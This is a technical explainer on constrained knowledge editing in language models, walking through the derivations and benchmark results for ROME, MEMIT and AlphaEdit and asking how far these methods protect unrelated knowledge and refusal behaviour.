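# Constrained knowledge editing and how well it protects a language model's other behavior

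## Editing one fact and measuring what else changes

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model says about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. Facts change when officeholders lose elections or companies move, and retraining a large model each time would be expensive. An editor (the program that makes the change) instead alters a small part of the model, or attaches something to it, to change one answer.

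Editing one fact can change a model's other behavior because the weights an editor adjusts also affect answers about other subjects, arithmetic, and refusals of dangerous requests. Constrained editors are designed to limit these side effects by using a projection, a penalty, or a memory kept separate from the model's weights. Judging how well they work requires some agreement on what should change after an edit, which is not always obvious.

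CounterFact, a widely used dataset of deliberately false facts, includes a test edit that moves Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. For some prompts, it is easy to tell whether the model's answer should change after this edit, but other cases are less clear.

| Prompt after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|
| "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Change to Glasgow |
| "AnadoluJet's headquarters are in" | Stay at Ankara |
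| "The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in" | Stay at Ankara |
| Which country is Gazi University in? | Disputed |
| Which universities have their headquarters in Glasgow? | Disputed |

The edit scope is the set of inputs whose answers ought to change, and the last two rows are borderline cases. The university might now be Scottish, or it might still be a Turkish university that is located in Scotland. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who introduced both CounterFact and an editor named ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, lean toward letting an edit also change the facts that follow from it. They edited GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, to place Liberty Island in Scotland, and were pleased when the edited model put Loch Lomond nearby. With a rival editor, the model put a university campus on the island, which they count as damage and call "essence drift". Neither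 change was requested, but the first is easier to defend.

ROME also edits facts in only one direction, so a model edited to place the university in Glasgow may not mention it when asked what is in Glasgow. Meng and colleagues treat the reversed fact as a second edit, but a user might reasonably consider the first edit incomplete without it.

### Writing a fact into a layer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of two components, attention and an MLP, to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small two-step network, processes each token separately. Its first step uses a matrix and a nonlinear function to produce an intermediate vector k. Its second step multiplies k by an output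 matrix W to produce the MLP's output, v = Wk.

ROME treats W as a memory that returns the value v when given the key k. This builds on a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues that MLP layers act as key-value memories, with individual neurons as the entries. ROME instead treats the whole matrix as one linear store.

The evidence for looking there comes from an experiment called causal tracing. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL a thousand factual prompts and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Then they restored one internal vector at a time to its clean value. Restoring a single vector in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

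That shows where an intervention has a strong effect, but not whether the fact is stored there. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) relay other researchers' warning that MLP neurons can show interpretable patterns without storing knowledge in any ordinary sense. Editing can work without settling this question. But every token of every prompt passes through the same W, including prompts that the model should refuse, so it still matters what else W does.

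A ROME edit takes three steps. The editor first runs the subject's name through the model behind a number of random openings and averages the keys at the name's last token, which gives k₁. Next it searches for a value v₁ that makes the model complete the prompt with "Glasgow". A second term in that search limits the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, on the prompt "Gazi University is a", so that the university stays a university. Last, it changes W so that k₁ returns v₁ exactly, while the total squared error on the other keys grows as little as possible. The change to add to W is

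Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The first bracket is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value W returns now. The second determines which other keys' outputs change. C summarizes the directions of ordinary keys, estimated from 100,000 keys collected on Wikipedia text, and its inverse steers the update away from the directions they use most. Since Δ is one column times one row (hence "rank-one"), it can only change outputs along a single vector, by an amount that depends on how much a key overlaps with C⁻¹k₁. This overlap is usually small, but it need not be zero.

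ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built MEMIT to insert thousands together. The new keys form the columns of a matrix K₁ and the wanted values form V₁. With that many facts MEMIT gives up on hitting every value exactly and minimizes a sum instead:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₀ holds the preserved keys, a sample of keys whose values the edit should leave alone, and V₀ = WK₀ holds those values. The second term therefore equals λ‖ΔK₀‖², the squared change on preserved keys, and λ sets how much that change costs relative to a badly fitted new fact. Write R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gap on the new facts. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

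(ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0

and collecting the terms in Δ gives the closed form:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This is the notation of Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*; the original paper has the same solution with λ folded into the K₀ part. The preservation term, λK₀K₀ᵀ, penalizes changes to preserved keys but doesn't forbid them. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, mistakenly write that MEMIT has no such term, and their version of the formula has λ times the identity matrix in its place. This makes the step from MEMIT to AlphaEdit, a later editor that confines edits to directions that stored knowledge does not use, look bigger than it was.

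For a single fact at a single layer, MEMIT's formula reduces to ROME's with λ added to the denominator, so both editors change W in the same direction, but MEMIT changes it less. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both as pursuing the same objective of preserving and memorizing, with memorization as a hard constraint in ROME and a least-squares target in MEMIT.

MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). Nobody can list the keys that a model learned in training, so K₀ again comes from Wikipedia text. The usual setting of λ = 15,000 has the same effect as including 15,000 typical Wikipedia keys, each with as much weight as one new fact. Meng and colleagues found that raising λ steadily increased specificity but reduced efficacy. However, the penalty protects only the behavior that Wikipedia text exercises, and encyclopedia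 articles look little like, for example, a user's request for help with a burglary.

### Scoring the edit and its neighbors

Nearly every paper on editing reports three scores. Efficacy is the share of edits where the model gives the new answer to the prompt used to make the edit. Generalization is the same share on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is the share of nearby facts that the edit leaves unchanged. It is one measure of locality, the broader aim that the model's output stays the same for inputs outside the edit scope.

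CounterFact has 21,919 records. Each contains a false statement to insert, two paraphrases, and usually ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that share the original true answer. If the false statement places Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara, the neighborhood prompts are about other organizations in Ankara. CounterFact uses these subjects because their keys are probably close to the edited one, so an overly broad edit should affect them first. The edit succeeds if the model gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara for the university, and a neighbor counts as preserved if the model still gives Ankara the higher probability. Separate measures check longer generated text for repetition and for consistency with the new fact.

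ZsRE is an older question-answering dataset, and its edits insert true facts. One record asks what year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service. It also includes a paraphrase of that question and one unrelated question, about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian labor dispute, ended. The two subjects are so far apart that only an edit that went badly wrong would change the answer to the unrelated question. Meng and colleagues made this point in 2022, and their results support it. Plain fine-tuning, which just trains on the new fact, lowered GPT-2 XL's specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2% on ZsRE, but from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact.

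Those starting points also show that a specificity score means little unless it is compared with the unedited model's score. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity. The unedited model's specificity was 83.5%, so MEMIT lost about ten points. An editor called MEND kept 83.0% specificity in the same test by leaving the model almost unchanged. Its efficacy was 15.7%, compared with 15.2% for the unedited model.

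The results also depend on how the edits are applied. Batch editing computes one update for many facts together, while sequential editing applies edits, or batches of edits, one after another to the same model, so damage can accumulate. ROME had to apply its 10,000 edits sequentially, and all three of its CounterFact scores landed within half a point of 50%. That is about chance on a two-way comparison, so it doesn't mean that half the neighboring facts survived. On ZsRE, where the model must produce the right token, specificity after 10,000 ROME edits was 0.9%.

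Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions, and only about a third of its answers matched the answer key. For the other two thirds, the test checks whether an edit preserved an answer that the model never gave. CounterFact's comparison is too lenient because it detects only a shift toward the edit's own target. If an edit with the target Glasgow also changed the model's answer for the Turkish Red Crescent's location from Ankara to Istanbul, the test would still count that as a pass as long as the model rated Ankara more likely than Glasgow. Liu and colleagues propose dropping the answer key and comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, most simply with KL divergence. That seems right, because an edit that leaves an unrelated answer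 unchanged has preserved locality even if the answer is wrong.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

Much of the scoring also relies on teacher forcing. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A teacher-forced test supplies the correct earlier tokens, whatever the model would have written. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name as one token, and the model would have begun with "Albert". The test marks the first token wrong and then feeds in "Wilhelm". After "Wilhelm Conrad", a model can predict "Röntgen" with little help from the question, so it may get two of the three tokens right in an answer it would not have written.

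On ZsRE questions where the unedited Llama model's own answer agreed with the dataset, Liu and colleagues measured a teacher-forced token accuracy of 40.6%. Where its answer disagreed, the accuracy was 37.6%, so it was only three points higher when the model had the fact.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested what happens without the help. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used editors to correct the questions that each model had answered wrongly. The protocol, which Yang and colleagues named WILD, differs from the usual one in four ways:

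- The prompt includes a task instruction, where older tests repeat the bare question from the edit.
- The model writes freely, each token following from its own earlier ones.
- The answer ends where the model stops it. Older tests cut it off at the length of the correct answer.
- A second language model judges the whole answer right or wrong, with no credit for matching some of the tokens.

Six editors tested on Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 96.8% efficacy under the usual scoring but 38.5% under WILD. ROME scored higher under WILD than most, at 58.5%, while two newer editors that store edits in added memory fell to 21.6% and 1.2%.

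Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem, but their controlled runs on Llama-3-8b suggest that the cut-off inflates scores at least as much. Replacing teacher forcing with free writing lowered ROME's score by only about two points with a bare question (98.5% to 96.7%) and by about eight with a task instruction. Letting the model finish its own answer lowered the score far more, from 95.4% to 47.8% with the bare question and from 78.3% to 55.6% with the instruction. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer.

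The drop comes from text the models generated after the target answer. One edited model gave "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. Another gave the target "April 1st" and continued into a false sentence about April 2nd. Part of the gap therefore comes from models that produced the new fact but didn't stop there, which is a different fault from failing to learn it. It is still a fault because users see the whole answer.

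Sequential editing under the same protocol went much worse. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, applied one at a time, ROME and MEMIT each got at most 0.2% right on any of the models. A form of fine-tuning did best, averaging about 40%, but it badly damaged unrelated answers. MEMIT improved when all 1,000 edits were applied in one batch, though no editor the researchers tried in batches reached 30%. High scores from older papers are therefore weak evidence that an edited model is usable, since they mostly show that an editor can raise the probability of certain tokens in a prepared setting.

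### Beyond the neighboring facts

Even a perfect specificity score covers only questions with short factual answers. The neighborhood prompts for Gazi University concern other institutions in Ankara, and ZsRE's locality prompts concern unrelated trivia. Neither dataset's prompts include a request that the model should refuse, a choice between two people who differ only in ethnicity, or a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that edits raise a model's uncertainty under small changes of wording and create local conflicts that the standard benchmarks miss, but these findings also concern facts.

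These are matters of disposition, a general tendency in how a model responds, as opposed to a single fact it can state. To measure them after an edit, researchers borrow tests that others designed for ordinary models:

- XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process. It measures whether a model refuses the first kind and answers the second. It includes no elaborate attempts to trick the model, so it misses how well refusals stand up to pressure.
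- ToxiGen is a large collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, some hateful and some benign. Depending on the setup, it measures whether a model recognizes the hateful ones or how toxic its own continuations are. Neither would reveal a model that stays polite and ranks job applicants by ethnicity.
- TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and it measures whether a model repeats them. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, include it among their checks on an edited model's general abilities. The answers come from the model's memory, so a good score leaves open whether the model would follow sound evidence placed in front of it.

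## AlphaEdit: confining edits to directions that stored knowledge does not use

MEMIT can change the values of preserved keys somewhat to fit new facts better. AlphaEdit is meant to avoid this by letting the weight matrix change only in directions that the preserved keys don't use, which in principle leaves their values exactly as they were. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *AlphaEdit*, which was one of three outstanding papers at the machine-learning conference ICLR (2025).

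### Building the projector

AlphaEdit collects its preserved keys K₀ from Wikipedia text, as MEMIT does. Fang and colleagues use 100,000 of them, and in Llama-3-8B each key is a list of 14,336 numbers.

The null space of K₀ is the set of directions in which a weight change does not affect the output for any preserved key. A direction u belongs to it if uᵀk = 0 for every column k of K₀. A matrix with 100,000 columns is unwieldy, so AlphaEdit uses K₀K₀ᵀ, a square matrix with one row for each entry in a key. It has the same null space as K₀. If uᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, then ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0, so u is perpendicular to every preserved key.

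A standard routine then computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and their eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared overlaps between its eigenvector and the preserved keys, so it is large for directions used heavily in the sample and zero for unused ones. AlphaEdit discards the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, stacks the others as the columns of a matrix Û, and forms the projector P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes the part of it that lies along the discarded directions.

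If the eigenvalues that remain are exactly zero, the guarantee takes two lines to prove. Every column of Û is perpendicular to every preserved key, so PK₀ = ÛÛᵀK₀ = 0. Therefore, for any Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀ = V₀

This holds however large Δ is and however many such updates the editor adds.

Real models typically lack such a null space, because 100,000 sampled keys in 14,336 dimensions have at least a small component in every direction. As Liu and colleagues point out in *BetaEdit*, K₀K₀ᵀ then has no zero eigenvalues, so protecting the sampled keys exactly would leave no direction to edit in. Even with a smaller sample, exact protection would block edits to any fact in the sample, because that fact's own key would be protected.

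Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues up to 0.01 as zero (*BetaEdit* gives the cutoff as 0.02). That turns the theorem into a bound. If every eigenvalue that remains is at most ε, then

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ ε‖ΔP‖²

The total squared change on the preserved keys is at most the threshold times the squared size of the update. Every edit can therefore cause some knowledge leakage, which is the measured change in the values of preserved keys. The bound keeps this leakage small only while the updates stay small.

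### Solving for the update

AlphaEdit then looks for the update of the form ΔP that best fits the new facts. It minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + μ‖ΔP‖²

The first term measures the error on the current batch, with K₁ and V₁ as in MEMIT. Kₚ holds the keys of facts from earlier batches, and the second term penalizes any change to their values. The last term, which Fang and colleagues add for stability, penalizes the size of the update. Its weight is 1 in their formula, though Liu and colleagues report that the usual setting is μ = 10. AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty on K₀ because the projection is supposed to make it unnecessary.

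Earlier edits get weaker protection than the Wikipedia sample. AlphaEdit computes P once, before any editing, and never updates it to include the edited facts. A later batch of edits can change those facts if that improves the fit enough.

With R = V₁ − WK₁ as before, setting the derivative to zero gives

(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP + μΔP = 0

and collecting the terms in ΔP gives the matrix to add to W:

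ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + μI)⁻¹

MEMIT's formula has K₀K₀ᵀ in place of μI and has no P. Fang and colleagues describe the difference as a single line of code. AlphaEdit takes almost no extra time because the editor can reuse P for every batch. Making 100 CounterFact edits to Llama3 took 223.24 seconds, compared with 222.51 for MEMIT.

Because P comes before the inverse in this formula, it isn't obvious that the result stays within the allowed directions. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which adapts the method to merging edits from several parties, contains a short proof that it does. Write A for K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ. Since PP = P,

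P(AP + μI) = PAP + μP = (PAP + μI)P

Multiplying by the inverse of each bracket gives P(AP + μI)⁻¹ = (PAP + μI)⁻¹P. The projector P can therefore move to the right end of the formula, where, if exact, it maps every preserved key it covers to zero.

### An example with two-number keys

A small example shows the effect of the projection. Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and the output is a single number. Then W is one row, an update is also a pair of numbers, and the output for a key changes by the dot product of the update and that key. Let the preserved key be (1, 0) and the edit key be (0.6, 0.8), and let the edit raise the edit key's output by 1.

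If the preserved key is ignored, the smallest update that achieves this is (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. This update also raises the preserved key's output by 0.6. The projector removes the first number of a key and keeps the second, which reduces the edit key to (0, 0.8). The update must now produce the whole change through the second number, so it becomes (0, 1.25) and doesn't change the preserved key's output.

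| Key | Change from the plain update (0.6, 0.8) | Change from the projected update (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit key (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Preserved key (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Unsampled key (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Unsampled key (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The last two rows are keys that the sample missed. For (0, 1), the projection makes the change larger, because the update has lost one of its two directions and must be larger along the other. For (0.8, 0.6), which lies mostly along the preserved direction, the projection makes the change somewhat smaller. The exact guarantee covers only the sampled keys and weighted sums of them. For any other key, the change can be larger than it would have been without the projection.

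The increase depends on how much the edit key overlaps with the preserved keys. With an edit key of (0.96, 0.28), the plain update would change the output for (0, 1) by 0.28, and the projected update would change it by about 3.57. AlphaEdit's penalty on update size limits such large updates but also weakens the edit.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same drawback, that projection can make edits less effective, particularly when the edit key has a large component in the heavily used directions. Its formula for AlphaEdit is slightly different because it multiplies MEMIT's finished update by P. Applying this to the plain update above would leave (0, 0.8), which produces only 0.64 of the required change. Fang and colleagues instead solve for the update again under the restriction, which increases 0.8 to 1.25.

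MEMIT's formula also gives (0, 1.25) in this example, for any positive penalty weight, because its penalty is zero for changes along a direction that no preserved key uses. The two editors differ in real models, where the preserved keys use every direction at least a little. MEMIT's penalty rises gradually with how heavily the sample uses a direction, whereas AlphaEdit forbids changes along directions above the threshold and treats all the others alike, including those just below it.

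The theorem is also limited to one matrix and the keys that enter it, while AlphaEdit edits five layers of Llama3, and attention passes information between tokens. If one token has an unprotected key, the change in its output can alter the keys of later tokens in the layers above. For a whole answer to stay the same, every token would need a protected key at every edited layer.

### The original experiments

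Fang and colleagues edited GPT-J, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama3 (8 billion). Each model received 2,000 facts, drawn at random from CounterFact or ZsRE, in 20 sequential batches of 100. The rival editors were fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, MEND, InstructEdit (an extension of MEND), and two methods that restrain weight updates to protect general abilities, PRUNE and RECT. These are some of the CounterFact results, with efficacy, generalization and specificity in that order, in percent:

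| Editor | Llama3 | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3 / 67.8 / 46.6 | 92.2 / 72.4 / 43.4 | 63.6 / 42.2 / 57.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 |
| RECT | 66.1 / 63.6 / 61.4 | 98.8 / 86.6 / 72.2 | 92.2 / 81.2 / 65.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 |

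AlphaEdit beat every other method in this comparison on all three scores, but the size of its lead varies a lot. On GPT-J, MEMIT already made almost all the edits, and AlphaEdit's main advantage was about 12 points of specificity. The gains were largest on Llama3, where Fang and colleagues report an efficacy gain of 32.85 points over the best baseline. That figure is the gap between AlphaEdit and RECT. Fine-tuning had higher efficacy than RECT, but the fine-tuned model produced very repetitive text.

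The paper reports an average improvement of 36.7%, but it's unclear what that measures. In the abstract, it is the gain that most editors of this family get from adding the projection, but in the introduction it is AlphaEdit's lead over the best-performing baselines. Fang and colleagues also reported average gains of 28.24% in editing and 42.65% in general abilities from adding the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT. All of these improvements are large, but the 36.7% shouldn't be read as a gain in how well unrelated knowledge survives.

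AlphaEdit's most impressive results are probably on tests of general ability. Fang and colleagues applied up to 3,000 edits to Llama3 and tracked its performance on six language tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting paraphrases, judging grammaticality, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. After 2,000 edits, models edited with the rival methods scored close to zero on all six. With AlphaEdit, scores stayed near those of the original model throughout, although later researchers found that the protection weakens with further edits.

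Fang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal vectors for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits. The distribution of these vectors barely changed under AlphaEdit but shifted clearly under the other editors. This is consistent with the projection limiting disturbance inside the model, but the overall distribution can stay similar even if the answers to some prompts change.

One test of longer writing used an edit that places Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania. When asked how to get there, one model edited with MEMIT wrote "Romania" over and over. The models edited with AlphaEdit wrote readable travel advice, though one called Bari, an Italian port, the capital of Romania. One sample isn't enough to tell whether the edits caused that mistake, since older models invent such things even without edits.

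After AlphaEdit edits, GPT-J could recall new facts when given the edited prompt or a paraphrase, but it rarely reasoned with them successfully. On MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that require combining an edited fact with others, it answered about 5% correctly, compared with about 3% after MEMIT edits. On two datasets about recent events and biographies, Fang and colleagues filtered out facts whose internal vectors were abnormally large, because forcing those edits could have made the model unstable. This precaution would be unnecessary if the projection fully protected existing behavior.

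### Why specificity still fell

Even in the original results, AlphaEdit lowered Llama3's specificity on CounterFact from 89.48% to 67.88%, and Suresh and Hariharan got a similar 68.96% when they repeated the test. For a net 22 of every 100 neighborhood prompts, the model switched from favoring the true answer to favoring the false one from the edit. This is the smallest loss on Llama3 among the editors in the table above, but it is large for a method with a proof that preserved knowledge stays unchanged.

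The proof and the result are compatible because they concern different keys. The proof covers keys in the Wikipedia sample, under an exact projector. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts deliberately test keys close to the edited one. One record moves Acolman Municipality from Mexico to Poland, and its neighborhood prompts ask about places such as Guadalajara, Cancún and Chichen Itza. (One of them asks about the 1960 Summer Olympics, which took place in Rome, so not every lost point is a lost fact.)

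Nothing ensures that the sample includes the keys these prompts produce. Even if it does, a key can have a small component along the lightly used directions that AlphaEdit leaves open. For a single edit with key k₁ and no size penalty, another key k receives this fraction of the edit's change:

(Pk)ᵀ(Pk₁) / ‖Pk₁‖²

If Guadalajara's key resembles Acolman's after the projection, the edit also shifts the model's answer for Guadalajara toward Poland. One such shift might be too small to change which country the model prefers, but the test comes after 2,000 edits, and their shifts could add up.

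On ZsRE, where the other keys are far from the edit, Llama3's specificity was 31.89% before editing and 32.55% after. This is consistent with the explanation, although most damage would not show up on ZsRE's unrelated questions anyway.

Fang and colleagues also varied the size of the sample. With only 10% of the data used for K₀, AlphaEdit still made the edits on Llama3 (95.21% efficacy), but CounterFact specificity dropped from 67.88% to 56.12%. Specificity fell by seven to eight points on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. These drops would be expected if the projection protects only the sampled keys and others that resemble them. But they are hard to reconcile with an experiment in *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), where switching the projection off entirely changed all three scores little.

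Removing more directions doesn't solve the problem either. When Yang, Fu and colleagues did this on Llama3 by lowering the eigenvalue threshold, specificity rose, but efficacy and generalization fell sharply. They attribute the drop to the loss of directions that also carry information the edit needs. That seems especially plausible for CounterFact, where Acolman and Guadalajara are both places in Mexico and appear in prompts about the same property. An edit that avoided every direction the neighbors use would probably have too few left to change the target.

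Fang and colleagues also found this trade-off in GRACE, which keeps edits in a small added memory instead of changing the weights. On Llama3, GRACE's specificity was 72.23%, higher than AlphaEdit's, but its generalization was only 50.14%. The researchers consider AlphaEdit's lower specificity acceptable because AlphaEdit needs no extra storage.

### Safety and fairness tests

Fang and colleagues did not test refusals, toxicity or demographic bias. Their additional datasets cover recent facts, biographies, multi-step questions and long-form writing, and the six general tasks measure language skills and knowledge. For future work, they suggest that the projection could help improve abilities such as safety or mathematics without degrading others. In their ethics statement, they warn that people could use editing to insert false or harmful information, which concerns the content of edits rather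 than their side effects.

The stable scores on general tasks are still weak evidence that AlphaEdit preserves a model's refusals of dangerous requests. A model that has collapsed into repeating "Romania" can't usefully refuse a request, and AlphaEdit avoided that kind of collapse in these tests. But a model could keep classifying film reviews correctly while refusing fewer dangerous requests. Like MEMIT's penalty, the projection protects only what the model uses to process Wikipedia text.

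## How well AlphaEdit's guarantee holds in practice

Because AlphaEdit's projector is approximate in real models, every edit can slightly change the layer's outputs for the preserved keys. How much this matters depends on how quickly these changes accumulate and how much of AlphaEdit's stability comes from the projection.

### Leakage over 2,000 edits

In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues measured the build-up directly. They edited Llama3-8B one fact at a time, added together all the updates so far, and computed the knowledge leakage:

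‖(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)K₀ − V₀‖

AlphaEdit's leakage grew over a run of 2,000 CounterFact edits, with or without the method's penalty on changing earlier edits. If the proof applied, the leakage would have stayed at zero, but it was often larger than that from MEMIT, which doesn't use a projection.

The two editors' usual settings could explain this, though it seems backwards. In practice, both editors compute K₀K₀ᵀ as an average over the sampled keys. With λ = 15,000, MEMIT penalizes a change along any direction by 15,000 times that direction's eigenvalue. AlphaEdit applies a constant penalty of 10 to every direction whose eigenvalue is below its cutoff of 0.02.

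| Eigenvalue of the direction | MEMIT's penalty per unit of squared change | AlphaEdit's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 450 | Change forbidden |
| 0.019 | 285 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 10 |

AlphaEdit restrains changes less than MEMIT does along every direction with an eigenvalue between about 0.0007 and 0.02. If many directions fall in that range, AlphaEdit will disturb the preserved keys more than MEMIT will.

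In longer runs, the consequences differed a lot between models. After 5,000 CounterFact edits made one at a time to Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy was 0%, while MEMIT, to which Liu and colleagues had added a similar penalty for changing earlier edits, still had 87.1%. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better, with 95.9% against MEMIT's 74.5%. By 10,000 edits, MEMIT had collapsed on Llama3-8B too, while AlphaEdit still had 82.6% on GPT-J. These scores count an edit only if the new answer is the model's top prediction, which is stricter than CounterFact's usual comparison.

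Some models seem to tolerate leakage much better than others. On Llama3-8B, leakage looks like a cause of the collapse. BetaEdit, which restores a penalty on the preserved keys, still worked on that model after 10,000 edits, and removing only that penalty returned efficacy to zero.

### What the projector contributes

*FisherEdit* (Yang et al.) found that AlphaEdit's default projector removes very little. In the Llama-3-8B layer examined, only a few dozen of the 14,336 eigenvalues were above the cutoff. The projector therefore keeps more than 99% of the directions, so applying it has almost no effect.

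They then made about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, both with and without the projector. Over most of the range of penalty weights they tried, the two versions had nearly the same efficacy, generalization and specificity.

Other results in the paper suggest that the projector has a small benefit. A control run with a plain penalty on update size and no projector had 72.22% specificity, compared with 74.95% for AlphaEdit at the same penalty weight. Efficacy was 99.90% in both. If the two runs were otherwise identical, the projector, which took 10.8 hours to prepare, raised specificity by two or three points.

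The size penalty mattered much more. With a weight of 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and all three scores collapsed. At 0.0001 the updates still had large spikes, and from 0.001 upward they stayed bounded. Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's robustness comes more from this penalty than from the projection.

I'd put it more narrowly: the penalty prevents runaway updates, and beyond that point its strength matters less.

 

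As the penalty grew from 0.001 to 1, the average of the three scores on Llama moved only from 88.54% to 87.73%, and specificity fell slightly. But on Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger penalty raised specificity from 62.55% to about 66%.

AlphaEdit's penalty for changing earlier edits may matter as much as either of these. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty substantially improved efficacy and MMLU scores over 2,000 edits. Yang and colleagues kept the penalty when they switched the projector off, which may partly explain why so little changed. Their comparison also stops at about 1,000 edits, so it can't rule out that the projector matters more in longer runs.

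Ikram and colleagues make a seemingly opposite criticism in *CrispEdit*, that requiring no change at all on preserved keys is too restrictive. The two criticisms can both be right because they concern different cutoffs. AlphaEdit would have no directions left to edit in with a cutoff of zero, but it has nearly all of them with a cutoff of 0.02. Yang and colleagues found that between these extremes, each gain in specificity came with some loss of efficacy.

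### Repeating the original experiments

Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit's released code on the three models from the original paper. After 2,000 edits, efficacy, generalization and specificity on both CounterFact and ZsRE were all within about two points of the published scores. The original paper's main results therefore replicate in the setting it describes.

They then tested AlphaEdit on five newer and mostly smaller models. It did very well on Qwen2.5-3B, reaching 99.80% efficacy on CounterFact while specificity fell only four points, from 84.01% to 79.97%. It also worked on the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, though specificity fell by more than 20 points on each. On Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), efficacy was only 48.85% and 45.25%.

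For Phi-3, the test itself may be at fault. The unedited model wrote fluent, accurate text, yet for "The capital of France is" it gave Berlin a slightly higher probability than Paris, with both below 0.02%. Even before editing, it gave CounterFact's false answers a higher probability than the true ones 46% of the time, which is so close to random that the comparison can't reveal much about an edit's effect. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Phi-3's fused matrices, which store several of the usual weight matrices as one, could disrupt the step that locates facts. That seems a weak explanation, because fusing matrices doesn't change what they compute, and Phi-3 keeps the matrix that AlphaEdit edits separate.

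Gemma-2's first scores were near zero partly because its tokenizer added a start-of-text marker to every answer. Suresh and Hariharan corrected this, and the unedited model then rated Paris far above Berlin, but the edits still failed. They blame a normalization step that rescales the MLP's output before the model adds it to the token's vector. AlphaEdit chooses its update as if the change Δk reached the rest of the model directly. In Gemma-2, what arrives is

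norm((W + Δ)k) − norm(Wk)

Normalization could explain why the edits miss their targets, but it can't be the whole explanation. Olmo-3 also normalizes the MLP's output at this point, and Yang and colleagues got 99.48% efficacy from AlphaEdit on its 7-billion-parameter version. Normalization doesn't undermine the preservation proof, because if Δk is exactly zero, the two terms are equal and their difference is zero.

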